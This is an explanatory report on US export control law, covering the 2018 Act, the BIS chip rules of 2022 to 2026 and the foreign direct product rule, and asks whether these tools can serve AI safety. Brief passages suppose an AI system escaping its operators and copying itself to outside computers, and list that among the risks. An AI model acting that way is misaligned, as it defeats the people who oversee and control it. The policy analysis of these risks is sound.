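# Using US Export Control Law for AI Safety

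## What are US export controls, and why consider them for AI safety?

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, who may receive them, and how recipients may use them. Most products need no permission, but those with both civilian and military uses may require a license from the Commerce Department. Since 2022, the most contested of these products have been the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, which the US government restricted mainly to slow China's military and technological progress. Some lawyers and policy researchers, worried that AI could escape human control or help someone kill a great many people, have asked whether the same law could also help reduce those risks.

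### The law, the agency and the list

Today's system rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act), which Congress passed as part of a defense authorization bill. Its 1979 predecessor had been defunct for most of the previous two decades, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's guide. Presidents had kept the controls in force through executive orders and a national emergency, renewed every year, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The 2018 Act gave the controls a permanent basis and otherwise wrote existing practice into law, so exporters noticed little change. But one provision ordered the President to run an ongoing search for "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and AI was among the informal candidates from the start.

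The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. The list has more than 3,000 entries, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the powers the government could already use on advanced AI, published by the legal research institute LawAI. Each entry has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters use a product's number and destination to determine whether a shipment needs a license.

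A product that is not on any control list can still need an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that may not receive certain goods without a license. A license is also required to export any US product, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will help to make a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately avoid finding out. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that these "catch-all" controls are about thirty years old and already cover AI software.

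### What counts as an export

Congress defined the basic terms in the 2018 Act (50 U.S.C. § 4801), and the definitions are broader than the everyday meanings.

| Term | Meaning | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A commodity, software or technology; "technology" includes information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item | An Nvidia H200 chip |
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | A chip company ships processors from California to Singapore |
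| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another, or releasing its technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States | A reseller in Malaysia sells the processors on to a buyer in China |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A data center in Thailand sells its chips to another Thai company |
| Deemed export (the lawyers' name for it) | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A lab in San Francisco shows the weights of a controlled model to an engineer on a work visa |

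Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. A "foreign person" is anyone other than a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, so the engineer could freely show the same weights to a colleague with a green card. The example also assumes that BIS controls the weights. BIS created a classification (4E091) for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026.

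Some activities that are very important for AI are not exports. A company that trains a model in Texas with an entirely American staff sends nothing to anyone foreign, and CSET lists this kind of activity among those the controls do not reach. According to LawAI, the EAR also generally cannot restrict software that its makers have published for anyone to download. A foreign customer who rents chips over the internet receives no chips, code or weights.

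### How a license works

Suppose a chip company wants to sell 5,000 AI processors to a Thai-owned data center in Thailand, a sale that has required a license since November 2026. The steps and time limits below come from BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*.

1. The company files its application through an online system called SNAP-R, which costs nothing to use. Congress forbade fees for export licenses.
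2. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS checks the classification. It can ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no license, approve it, warn the company that it intends to refuse, or refer the case to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.
3. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.
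4. If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting agency then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11. Another five days allow an appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary, which also has 11 days. The last appeal, again within five days, goes to the President.

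Those limits add up to 90 days, the longest BIS can take before it must settle a case or send it to the President. A hard case can take longer, because the clock stops while officials check the buyer, negotiate conditions with the applicant or wait for assurances from a foreign government.

BIS publishes in advance how it will review license applications. For some sales it applies a "presumption of denial", which means it will probably refuse the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, and for others it reviews each case on its merits. Under section 4813 the Commerce Department can also attach conditions that bind the foreign buyer as well as the American seller, and it can suspend or revoke a license after granting it. These powers may be the most useful part of the system for AI safety, because an approval can carry obligations that last as long as the buyer holds the chips,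 such as limits on who may use them.

### A notice to one company

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single firm. Section 4813(a)(15) of the 2018 Act provides for informing people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license to export. Practitioners call this notice an is-informed letter, though CSET notes that BIS may give it orally. Once notified, the company may not export the product without a license, even if that product would otherwise need none.

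BIS sent the best-known of these letters to Nvidia on August 26, 2022. It immediately required the company to get a license to send its A100 chip, the forthcoming H100, or any system containing them to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later in a securities filing, which Shacknews excerpted in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which concerns military users and uses in a handful of countries, and said that BIS rarely used such letters. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that Nvidia estimated up to $400 million of its sales were at risk.

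The letter also blocked exports that BIS apparently did not mean to stop, because BIS issued it quickly, without anyone outside the government reviewing the text first. According to a second Nvidia filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, the government soon authorized the exports Nvidia needed to continue developing the H100 and to support its American A100 customers until March 2023.

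LawAI values the letter because it lets BIS skip the slow process of proposing a rule and collecting comments. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Congress also exempted published export rules from that process, and BIS used the exemption for its chip rules of January and November 2026. Unlike a published rule, though, a letter binds only one company, and competitors may never hear of it.

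### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, six weeks after the Nvidia letter, BIS published a general rule that restricted AI chips for China. Nvidia then sold slightly altered versions, the A800 and H800. A year later BIS restricted those too and began to require licenses worldwide for sales to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiered licensing for chips worldwide and the first controls on model weights. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial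 Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Policy then loosened further: in January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It tightened again on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule now in force. Exporters need a license for chips that they know will go into data centers serving Chinese and other arms-embargoed companies on a large scale, and for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Throughout, the foreign direct product rule has extended the controls to many chips that factories abroad make with American technology.

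### Why people concerned with safety look to this machinery

Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to control. Ideas spread through papers and conversations, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that only a few companies supply. Nvidia designs most of the ones sold outside China, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's supply. A government that wanted to know how much computing power someone was gathering would therefore have only a few companies to monitor.

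BIS already collects some data on chip shipments. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200-class chips, requires applicants to state how many units they have shipped to American customers and certify that their shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of that number. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Applicants must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that BIS approved that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, based on records a House committee released in November 2026. The records list the chips as approved but not yet shipped.

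BIS also has a unit, total processing performance (TPP), that lets officials add up the computing power of different kinds of chips. It rates a chip by how many operations it performs per second and how many bits each operation handles. The November 2026 control on data centers applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, so about 570 of the fastest chips it covers would reach the data center threshold. A limit on the computing power of a country or a company would need this kind of arithmetic, but it would still miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms make for themselves.

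Export controls are also attractive because the powers and the staff already exist. Under the full system of oversight that LawAI describes, the government would track and license both hardware and the training of advanced models, and license the models' spread. LawAI concludes that existing law cannot deliver all of this, and that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. But it ranks export controls among the most promising existing powers, and BIS was already using them for hardware when LawAI wrote. The largest gap is domestic, because American companies train many of the most capable models, and a chip that stays in the United States with an American buyer needs no export license.

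### Safety and rivalry

Export controls can work well and still do little for safety, depending on what officials use them for. Officials can use them for safety, to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI whoever builds it, or for rivalry, to gain an advantage over another state. The catastrophe could come from loss of human control, misuse that causes mass casualties, or a race that leaves no time for precautions. Congress did not separate the two purposes in the 2018 Act. The Act's statement of policy lists preventing terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction alongside preserving American military superiority and leadership in technology.

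The two purposes often lead to the same decision. LawAI gives a hypothetical in which BIS finds that a model could help terrorists or foreign states make biological weapons. An official who feared a pandemic and an official who feared a hostile government would both refuse to allow the model's export to that government's laboratory.

Rivalry and safety call for different treatment of American companies. An American company might want to fill a data center in Brazil with advanced chips and train its largest model there after very little testing. If the goal is to compete with rivals, the government should approve the export, because it strengthens an American company. If the goal is safety, the company's nationality doesn't matter, and an official would withhold the license until the company showed what precautions it was taking. BIS has in effect decided this case in the company's favor.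 Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, companies with American headquarters or an American parent need no license in the five added countries, provided that the exporter reports the sale. BIS added those countries because chips might leak from them to others, and the exception makes sense for that concern. For safety it is close to backwards, because it exempts some of the companies that build the most capable models.

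*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connected the November rule with growing concern about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design. However, BIS based its restrictions on where a customer is headquartered, and said the aim was to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models.

Rivalry could also serve safety indirectly. If American laboratories were far enough ahead, they could slow down without losing their lead and test their systems before going further. This would work only if they did slow down, which no chip license now requires.

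Can officials use a law that Congress wrote largely with rival states in mind to reduce dangers that may come just as easily from American laboratories? And would such controls last? The 2018 Act is permanent, but BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, issued under that Act, four months after publishing it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

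## Does the 2018 Act allow controls for safety reasons?

The 2018 Act allows some controls for safety reasons. In section 4811, which sets out the purposes of export controls, Congress named several dangers that AI could make worse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, though it did not mention AI. It left out other dangers that worry safety researchers, and it added limits that would make a control aimed at American companies hard to justify.

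### The purposes in section 4811

Section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code states the Act's policy in eleven paragraphs. Section 4812 requires the President to control exports in order to carry out the first ten, so every control must serve a purpose found in those ten.

Under paragraph (1), officials may use export controls only after "full consideration" of the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or to fulfill declared US international obligations.

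Paragraph (2) lists the purposes in more detail:

- (A) keeping items out of certain uses: the spread of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, destabilizing arms purchases, terrorism, military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure
- (B) and (C) preserving American military superiority and strengthening the defense industry
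- (D) carrying out US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy"
- (E) carrying out obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements
- (F) helping American forces work with those of NATO and other close allies
- (G) keeping national security controls focused on core technologies that could pose a serious threat

Paragraph (3) concerns American technological leadership, and the rest mostly concern how to run the system. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025), a law review comment on the Entity List, treats the purposes in (A) as the traditional ones and the others as an extension of them. The traditional purposes are more useful for AI safety because most of them describe a harmful use, whoever the user is, while several of the newer ones concern American strength.

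### Four safety aims

| Safety aim | Closest text | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI from helping with biological weapons | (2)(A), weapons of mass destruction and terrorism | Direct |
| Stop AI cyberattacks | (2)(A), critical infrastructure | Direct for attacks on critical infrastructure; most others need the foreign-policy clause |
| Prevent loss of control of an AI system | None | Possible only through the foreign-policy clause or an international commitment |
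| Slow a race | (2)(B) if only rivals slow down; (2)(E) if everyone does | Direct against rivals; otherwise needs an international commitment |

Controls are easiest to justify for biological weapons. Suppose BIS found that an unreleased American model could guide someone with little training through making a pathogen, and required a license to send its weights abroad. BIS would be controlling the release of an item for use in spreading weapons of mass destruction, and perhaps in terrorism. It would also have to meet the threshold in paragraph (1). A terrorist's pathogen adds nothing to any country's military potential, so BIS would have to rely on foreign policy or a declared international obligation. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1975, creates such an obligation by forbidding its members to help anyone acquire these weapons.

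The Act could still cover the model even though it would have many harmless uses too, because Congress defined dual-use items as those with civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement ones. However, clause (G) would stop BIS from using this reason to control every large model. BIS would need evidence that the models it chose could give real help with a weapon.

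Section 4812 also lets BIS control what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with chemical or biological weapons, in addition to controlling items. CSET points out that an American who uses a foreign or freely downloadable model to help develop a pathogen already breaks the rules, even though BIS does not control the model.

The text on cyberattacks is narrower, covering items for use in "activities undertaken specifically to cause significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure." That includes an attack that shuts down a power grid but not the theft of a retailer's customer records. A ransomware attack on a hospital is a less clear case, because the disruption is deliberate but done for money. If the attacker is a foreign state, BIS could use the purpose concerning military programs that pose a threat, or its power, which Congress widened in December 2022,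 over Americans who assist foreign military, security or intelligence services. For most other attacks, it would need the foreign-policy clause.

The Act does not clearly cover loss of control. The uses in (A) all involve people who want the weapon or the damage, and a company that loses control of its own model wants neither. Congress was almost certainly thinking of human saboteurs when it included "activities undertaken specifically" to disrupt infrastructure. One could argue that the phrase also covers a runaway system attacking a power grid, but BIS would have to predict the attack before it required a license. Clause (G) is about how narrowly officials should aim a control that already has a purpose. Its wording seems closer to loss of control, since it refers to technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat," but nobody is "using" a system that has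 escaped its operators.

The previous law came slightly closer to covering safety. In the findings of the 1979 Act, Congress asked for special attention to exports that were hazardous to public health and the environment and were banned or severely restricted in the United States. Section 4811 of the 2018 Act contains nothing similar. Even the old wording would not have helped much, because the United States does not ban advanced AI models at home.

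The remaining basis for safety controls is foreign policy. A President could declare that the United States opposes the development of uncontrollable AI anywhere, and BIS could then carry out that policy by requiring foreign buyers of chips to test their models. Congress wrote "including" before human rights and democracy, so they are only examples of the policies the clause covers. But BIS would have to show that the control was necessary to further the policy "significantly," which would be difficult if the government imposed no similar requirement on companies at home.

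Whether the Act supports slowing an AI race depends on who would be slowed. A license denial that holds back a rival's military AI fits the clauses on threatening military programs and American superiority. If the aim is to give everyone, including American companies, more time for precautions, those clauses don't help, and paragraph (3) weighs against that aim. The best remaining clause is (E), which covers "commitments" and "arrangements" as well as formal agreements, so a promise to other countries would not have to be a Senate-approved treaty. If the United States agreed with other governments to limit computing power, BIS would gain a purpose it now lacks, though it could still act only on exports and on the listed activities of Americans.

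### Controls for purposes other than rivalry

The human-rights controls are the most useful precedent for safety, because BIS has used the foreign-policy clause to defend one of them in court. The Commerce Department announced in 2012 that human-rights abuses could put a foreign company on the Entity List. It first listed companies for that reason in October 2019, over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In July 2020 it added Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a spinning mill there, for allegedly using forced labor. The company disputed this and sued.

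Changji Esquel based its legal argument on a close reading of the Act. Congress told the Commerce Department to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to" section 4811(2)(A). Human rights appear only in section 4811(2)(D), so the company argued that they could not be a reason for listing anyone. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas, writing for a federal appeals court, found that the company was unlikely to succeed. He relied on section 4813(a)(16), which lets the department take any other action that is necessary to carry out the Act and that no law prohibits. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, so listing abusers helps to carry it out. On this reading, the department must list foreign persons it has determined to be threats under (A) and may list others for the Act's remaining purposes.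 BIS wrote its position on human rights into the EAR in March 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023).

By the same reasoning, BIS could list a foreign laboratory for reckless AI development if US foreign policy opposed such development. However, two facts weaken the precedent. First, Congress named human rights in the clause but not AI safety. Second, almost all the companies that *Changji* mentions as listed for human-rights abuses were Chinese, with some Burmese ones, so BIS has mostly used a purpose unrelated to rivalry against companies from a rival state.

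BIS also controls ordinary goods for human-rights reasons. Under section 742.7 of the EAR, exporters need a license to send police batons, riot shields, polygraphs and similar equipment to most countries outside a group of allies. These crime-control rules go back to the 1979 Act. In October 2020 BIS began considering human rights when reviewing license applications for nearly all controlled items, not only police equipment.

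Controls on chemical and biological weapons are an even closer precedent for AI safety controls, because they depend much more on what someone might make than on who is buying. The catch-all license requirement for these weapons applies worldwide, including to exports to friendly countries. BIS also lists specific equipment, such as fermenters with a capacity of 20 liters or more, although vaccine makers use them too. Exporters don't need a license under that control to send them to members of the Australia Group, which coordinates these controls among governments.

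The January 2025 controls on laboratory equipment appear to be a precedent for AI in particular, and BIS did have AI in mind. Its rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology*, took effect on January 16, 2025, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. It covers two kinds of instrument, along with the technology for developing or producing them:

- Flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells at once, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or can perform spectral analysis.
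- Certain mass spectrometers that researchers use to identify and study whole proteins.

BIS reasoned that these instruments produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which "countries of concern" could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons." BIS was thus willing to control a machine because someone might train a dangerous AI system on the data it produces. The same logic would support controls on other inputs to AI, including chips.

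But the rule was mostly aimed at rivals. BIS gave national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism as its legal reasons, rather than the separate category for chemical and biological weapons. It applied a presumption of denial to China, Macau and some other countries. For other destinations that need a license, BIS asks whether the equipment would add significantly to a country's military potential, which is the first test in section 4811(1). FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), from a Washington think tank, likewise described the rule as an effort to keep China from acquiring commercial biotechnology that could boost its military power.

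### The limits Congress attached

The first limit is paragraph (1), which requires full consideration of the economy and allows controls "only to the extent necessary." The U.S. Congress used the same words in the 1979 Act, and BIS and its predecessors have still imposed many costly controls. But officials must consider the costs before acting, and a safety control that burdened the whole AI industry would have very large costs.

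Paragraph (3) is a greater obstacle. Congress declared that US national security requires the country to maintain its leadership in science and technology, and that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect leadership and apply what they learn "to avoid negatively affecting" it. Section 4812 makes this policy a duty by stating that the President "shall" maintain that leadership when using the Act. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law review note, argues that such economic considerations restrain the Act's power and that any future AI controls should be narrow. An official could answer that a disaster caused by an American model would damage American leadership more than a license requirement would. That is a reasonable argument for modest precautions, but it would hardly support a control designed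 to make American companies advance more slowly.

Paragraph (6) warns that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources, and says such controls "should be limited" to protecting specific US interests. That wording is milder than the "shall" or "only" that Congress used elsewhere. The warning matters much more for models than for chips. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a comparable model, an American license requirement does little to keep that capability from anyone, but no foreign company sells a substitute for the most advanced American chips on a large scale.

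The last sentence of section 4811, paragraph (11), is the most restrictive. Under it, the authority "may be exercised only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the first ten paragraphs. Most of the section reads as policy, but this sentence limits officials' power, so they cannot dismiss it as a preamble.

On a strict reading, each control would have to advance every objective. A license requirement for laboratory instruments would have to protect human rights, strengthen the defense industry and help NATO forces work together. Almost no control could do all that, and the chip controls could not. The strict reading also conflicts with paragraph (1), where Congress joined the two permitted ends with "or." And some of the ten paragraphs set goals for the system as a whole, such as being transparent, predictable and timely, which a single license requirement can do little to achieve.

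On the loosest reading, the controls must together serve all ten paragraphs, but each control needs to serve only one. BIS acts as though this were enough. For example, it did not claim that its controls on flow cytometers would help NATO. Katsas also did not discuss paragraph (11) when he explained why the Act probably allowed a listing based on human rights.

A middle reading fits the words best. Each control must serve at least one objective, and officials must consider the others and not try to defeat any of them. A license requirement that keeps pathogen-design models away from terrorists would pass. So would a rule that American companies must secure the weights they store in foreign data centers, if BIS had considered the cost. A control whose declared aim was to hold back American AI companies would probably fail, because its purpose would be to defeat paragraph (3). An international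 commitment would improve its chances, but BIS would still have to reconcile two conflicting objectives.

The reason BIS gives for a control may therefore matter as much as what the control does. Suppose BIS approved a chip export on condition that the buyer protect its model weights from theft and block requests for help with pathogens. BIS could justify these conditions as a precaution against biological weapons. The security measures might also make it harder for a misbehaving AI system to copy itself to outside computers, a safety benefit that the Act does not name. But BIS could not use the same justification for models that offer no help with weapons. Moloney recommends that officials cite the specific provision of the Act behind each Entity List decision, and this advice would apply even more to an unfamiliar kind of control.

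### The route for emerging technologies

Congress ordered a search for "emerging and foundational technologies" and gave it its own procedure in section 4817, which looks like the natural place for AI. Under the U.S. Code, the procedure works as follows.

1. The President sets up a permanent process in which the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with other agencies, identify technologies that are essential to US national security and that certain other controls do not already cover.
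2. The agencies draw on public information, classified intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and the advice of a technical committee, which also tries to identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. They must take three things into account: how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad.
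3. The process must include a period of notice and comment, when the public can respond. Congress exempted ordinary export rules from this step.
4. The Commerce Department then establishes "appropriate controls." It can publish a rule, or it can use interim controls, such as an is-informed letter to one company. With some exceptions, it must at least require a license for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.
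5. The State Department proposes that the relevant international export control groups adopt the control too. If a group has not done so after three years, the responsible agency can decide whether national security justifies continuing alone.

The department must also report to Congress on its actions at least every 180 days.

Interim controls apply to technology that the agencies have "identified," and the process for identifying it includes public comment. The natural reading is that Commerce can impose these controls without writing a rule, but only after identifying the technology. A defender of faster action could reply that Congress required a comment period somewhere in the process, not a new one for each technology. The question became important in June 2026, when, according to Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce cited this power in its letter restricting two Anthropic models.

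Commerce was slow to use the procedure at first. It collected public comments in January 2019 and August 2020, and a congressional commission then criticized it for not having drawn up the required lists, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. One control issued under the procedure is a good model for AI safety. In October 2021, after a public comment period, BIS began to control software that can design genetic material from digital sequences and operate the machines that assemble it. BIS was concerned that someone could use the software to make a pathogen without obtaining a sample. So BIS has already used section 4817 to control software because of what a malicious user might do with it.

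The procedure has drawbacks for AI models. The phrase "essential to the national security" is awkward for loss of control because it suggests a technology that the country needs and wants to keep for itself, which may not be true of a dangerous one. The three factors in step 2 are mostly about competition. Cremean applied them to AI and concluded that hardware controls have marginal benefits at best and may be counterproductive, and that software controls would do little. Her result might change for a safety control. A control that only delays the spread of a dangerous model may be a poor way to stay ahead of China, but the delay could still be valuable if it gave people time to prepare defenses, such as fixing the security flaws that the model could find.

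Another drawback of section 4817 is that Commerce may not use it to control technology described in section 1702(b), the part of IEEPA that protects personal communications and "informational materials." According to LawAI, it is unclear whether this exemption covers model weights sent abroad. If it does, Commerce could not use section 4817 to control them, but BIS could still use its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813.

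In May 2024, members of Congress tried to remove doubts like these with the ENFORCE Act, a bill that would have amended the 2018 Act to let BIS control certain AI systems. Its sponsor, Representative McCaul, said the government lacked the "clear tools" for AI systems that it had for hardware, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Control Legislation Proposed*. Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers unveil bill for easier AI model export controls* (2024) reported that the bill would also have removed obstacles in IEEPA to controlling open-source models. It did not become law. The bill suggests that its sponsors saw a gap in the law, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Changji's lawyers made a similar argument from a pending bill on human rights, and Katsas rejected it, partly because Congress might only want to settle a disputed question.

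## How far do the controls reach outside the United States?

BIS can control a chip that no American company designed, made or sold. Section 4812 of the 2018 Act applies to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States," even when a foreign person exports them. Congress did not define which foreign-made goods that phrase covers, so BIS defined it in its regulations. Since January 2025, that definition has covered almost every advanced AI chip in the world. A separate tool, the Entity List, lets BIS restrict exports to particular foreign organizations.

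BIS has two tests for foreign-made goods. Under the first, a product usually comes under US control if American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. The second, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made, so it can apply to a chip with no American parts.

### The foreign direct product rule

The rule is section 734.9 of the EAR, and it comes in many versions. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, counted ten. Kevin Wolf is a lawyer who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama. By August 2026 the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes had thirteen. They share the same basic test:

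1. Someone made the product directly with certain US technology or software, or made it in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the result of such technology or software. The version for advanced chips lists 27 classifications of technology and software that count.
2. The product is of a kind that the version covers. Some versions cover only particular listed goods, and others cover anything.
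3. The product is going to a place, a user or a use that the version names. In most of the newer versions, this applies only if the seller knows about it.

A product that meets all three conditions is "subject to the EAR," but it does not necessarily need a license. To determine whether it does, the seller must check the product's classification, destination, user and use, just as an exporter in California would.

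The first condition is easier to meet than it looks. Essential equipment includes testing machines, which can come from any country. If a Japanese company builds a tester using listed American technology, every chip from a factory that depends on that tester meets the condition. Wolf told the commission that all the world's semiconductors are made partly with such equipment.

BIS can also notify a single company that particular foreign-made products are under US control and need a license. This notice is the equivalent, for foreign-made products, of the is-informed letter that Nvidia received in 2022.

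### From Huawei to the whole world

BIS widened the rule because of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so American suppliers needed a license to sell to it. But TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because those chips were foreign products. In May 2020 BIS extended its control to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. In August 2020 it added any product made with listed US technology or equipment, if Huawei was a party to the deal or the product would go into Huawei's goods. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

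Wolf describes the August 2020 change as the model for every significant control of this type that BIS later imposed on China and Russia. BIS first wrote the Huawei version as a footnote to the Entity List, and a rule in the Federal Register (2022) moved it into section 734.9 with the others. Lawyers still call it "footnote 1." The main versions that matter for AI are these:

| Date | Foreign-made products covered | Place, user or use |
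|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Anything made with listed US technology, software or equipment | Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List |
| October 2022, advanced computing | AI chips above certain performance levels, and computers containing them | China |
| October 2022, supercomputer | Anything made with listed US technology, software or equipment | Building, running or repairing a supercomputer in China |
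| October 2022, "footnote 4" | Anything made with listed US technology, software or equipment | 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List |
| October 2023 | AI chips, with more types covered | Several dozen more countries, and companies anywhere with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country |
| December 2024 | Certain chipmaking machines | China and other arms-embargoed countries |
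| January 2025 | AI chips, and the weights of some advanced models | Anywhere |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the three October 2022 versions of the foreign direct product rule. The supercomputer version is the closest to a limit on computing power, because it depends on how much a machine can compute within a given space. Once a machine in China exceeds that threshold, even a cooling pump for it can need a license if the pump's maker used listed US technology.

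The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) also extended US controls to foreign-made machines because of a part inside them. A Korean chipmaking machine, for example, can come under US control because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment.

The January 2025 version of the foreign direct product rule for model weights treated computer chips as the plant and the weights as its product. If a Brazilian company had trained a sufficiently advanced model in Brazil on controlled chips, the weights would have been subject to US law, even if no American took part. BIS abandoned this version without enforcing it, but the idea could still matter for safety because a similar rule would let BIS control models that foreign laboratories train abroad.

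According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide scope for chips when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026.

### One chip, step by step

Suppose a company in London designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 10,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the London company sells 2,000 of the chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia.

TSMC's factories use equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials, so the chip meets the first condition. If the designers in London used listed American design software, the chip meets that condition a second way. It is also the right kind of chip, because data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 fall under classification 3A090. This version now covers all destinations, so the chip is subject to the EAR before it leaves Taiwan.

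Whether the sale needs a license is a separate matter. Until November 19, 2026, it would not have needed one. Since then, advanced chips going to Malaysia have required a license unless the buyer is American or has an American parent.

| Change to the example | Subject to the EAR? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes |
| The data center's parent company is American | Yes | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
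| The data center is in Ireland, with Irish owners and customers | Yes | No |
| The data center is in Ireland, but the seller knows that a Chinese company will rent 1,500 of the chips | Yes | Yes, because 1,500 chips exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP |
| The chip is too slow for 3A090 | Not under the advanced-computing version | Usually not, unless the buyer is on the Entity List |
| Nobody uses listed US technology, software or equipment to design or make the chip | No, unless it has enough American parts | No |

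Moving the factory from Taiwan to South Korea would not take the chips outside US control, since Korean factories use the same kinds of equipment. To make equally fast chips outside that control, the companies would have to replace every essential machine and program that traces back to listed American technology.

The control also applies after the sale. If the Malaysian company resells the chips to another company in Malaysia, that transfer needs a license. Under BIS's November rule, a data center owner who begins renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs a license, even if the original sale was legal.

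For safety, the worldwide jurisdiction may be more important than the present license requirements. BIS already has authority over the chip in Ireland but chooses not to require a license. It could add Ireland to the list of destinations by amending a paragraph, as it did for Malaysia, and it could then attach safety conditions to each approval. (Whether such licenses could add up to a limit on the world's computing power is a harder question.)

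BIS depends on foreign companies to make its controls work abroad. TSMC has to know what it is making and for whom, and a customer can lie. In 2024, chips that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a Huawei AI processor. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the duties of chip factories and packaging companies. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips.

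### The Entity List

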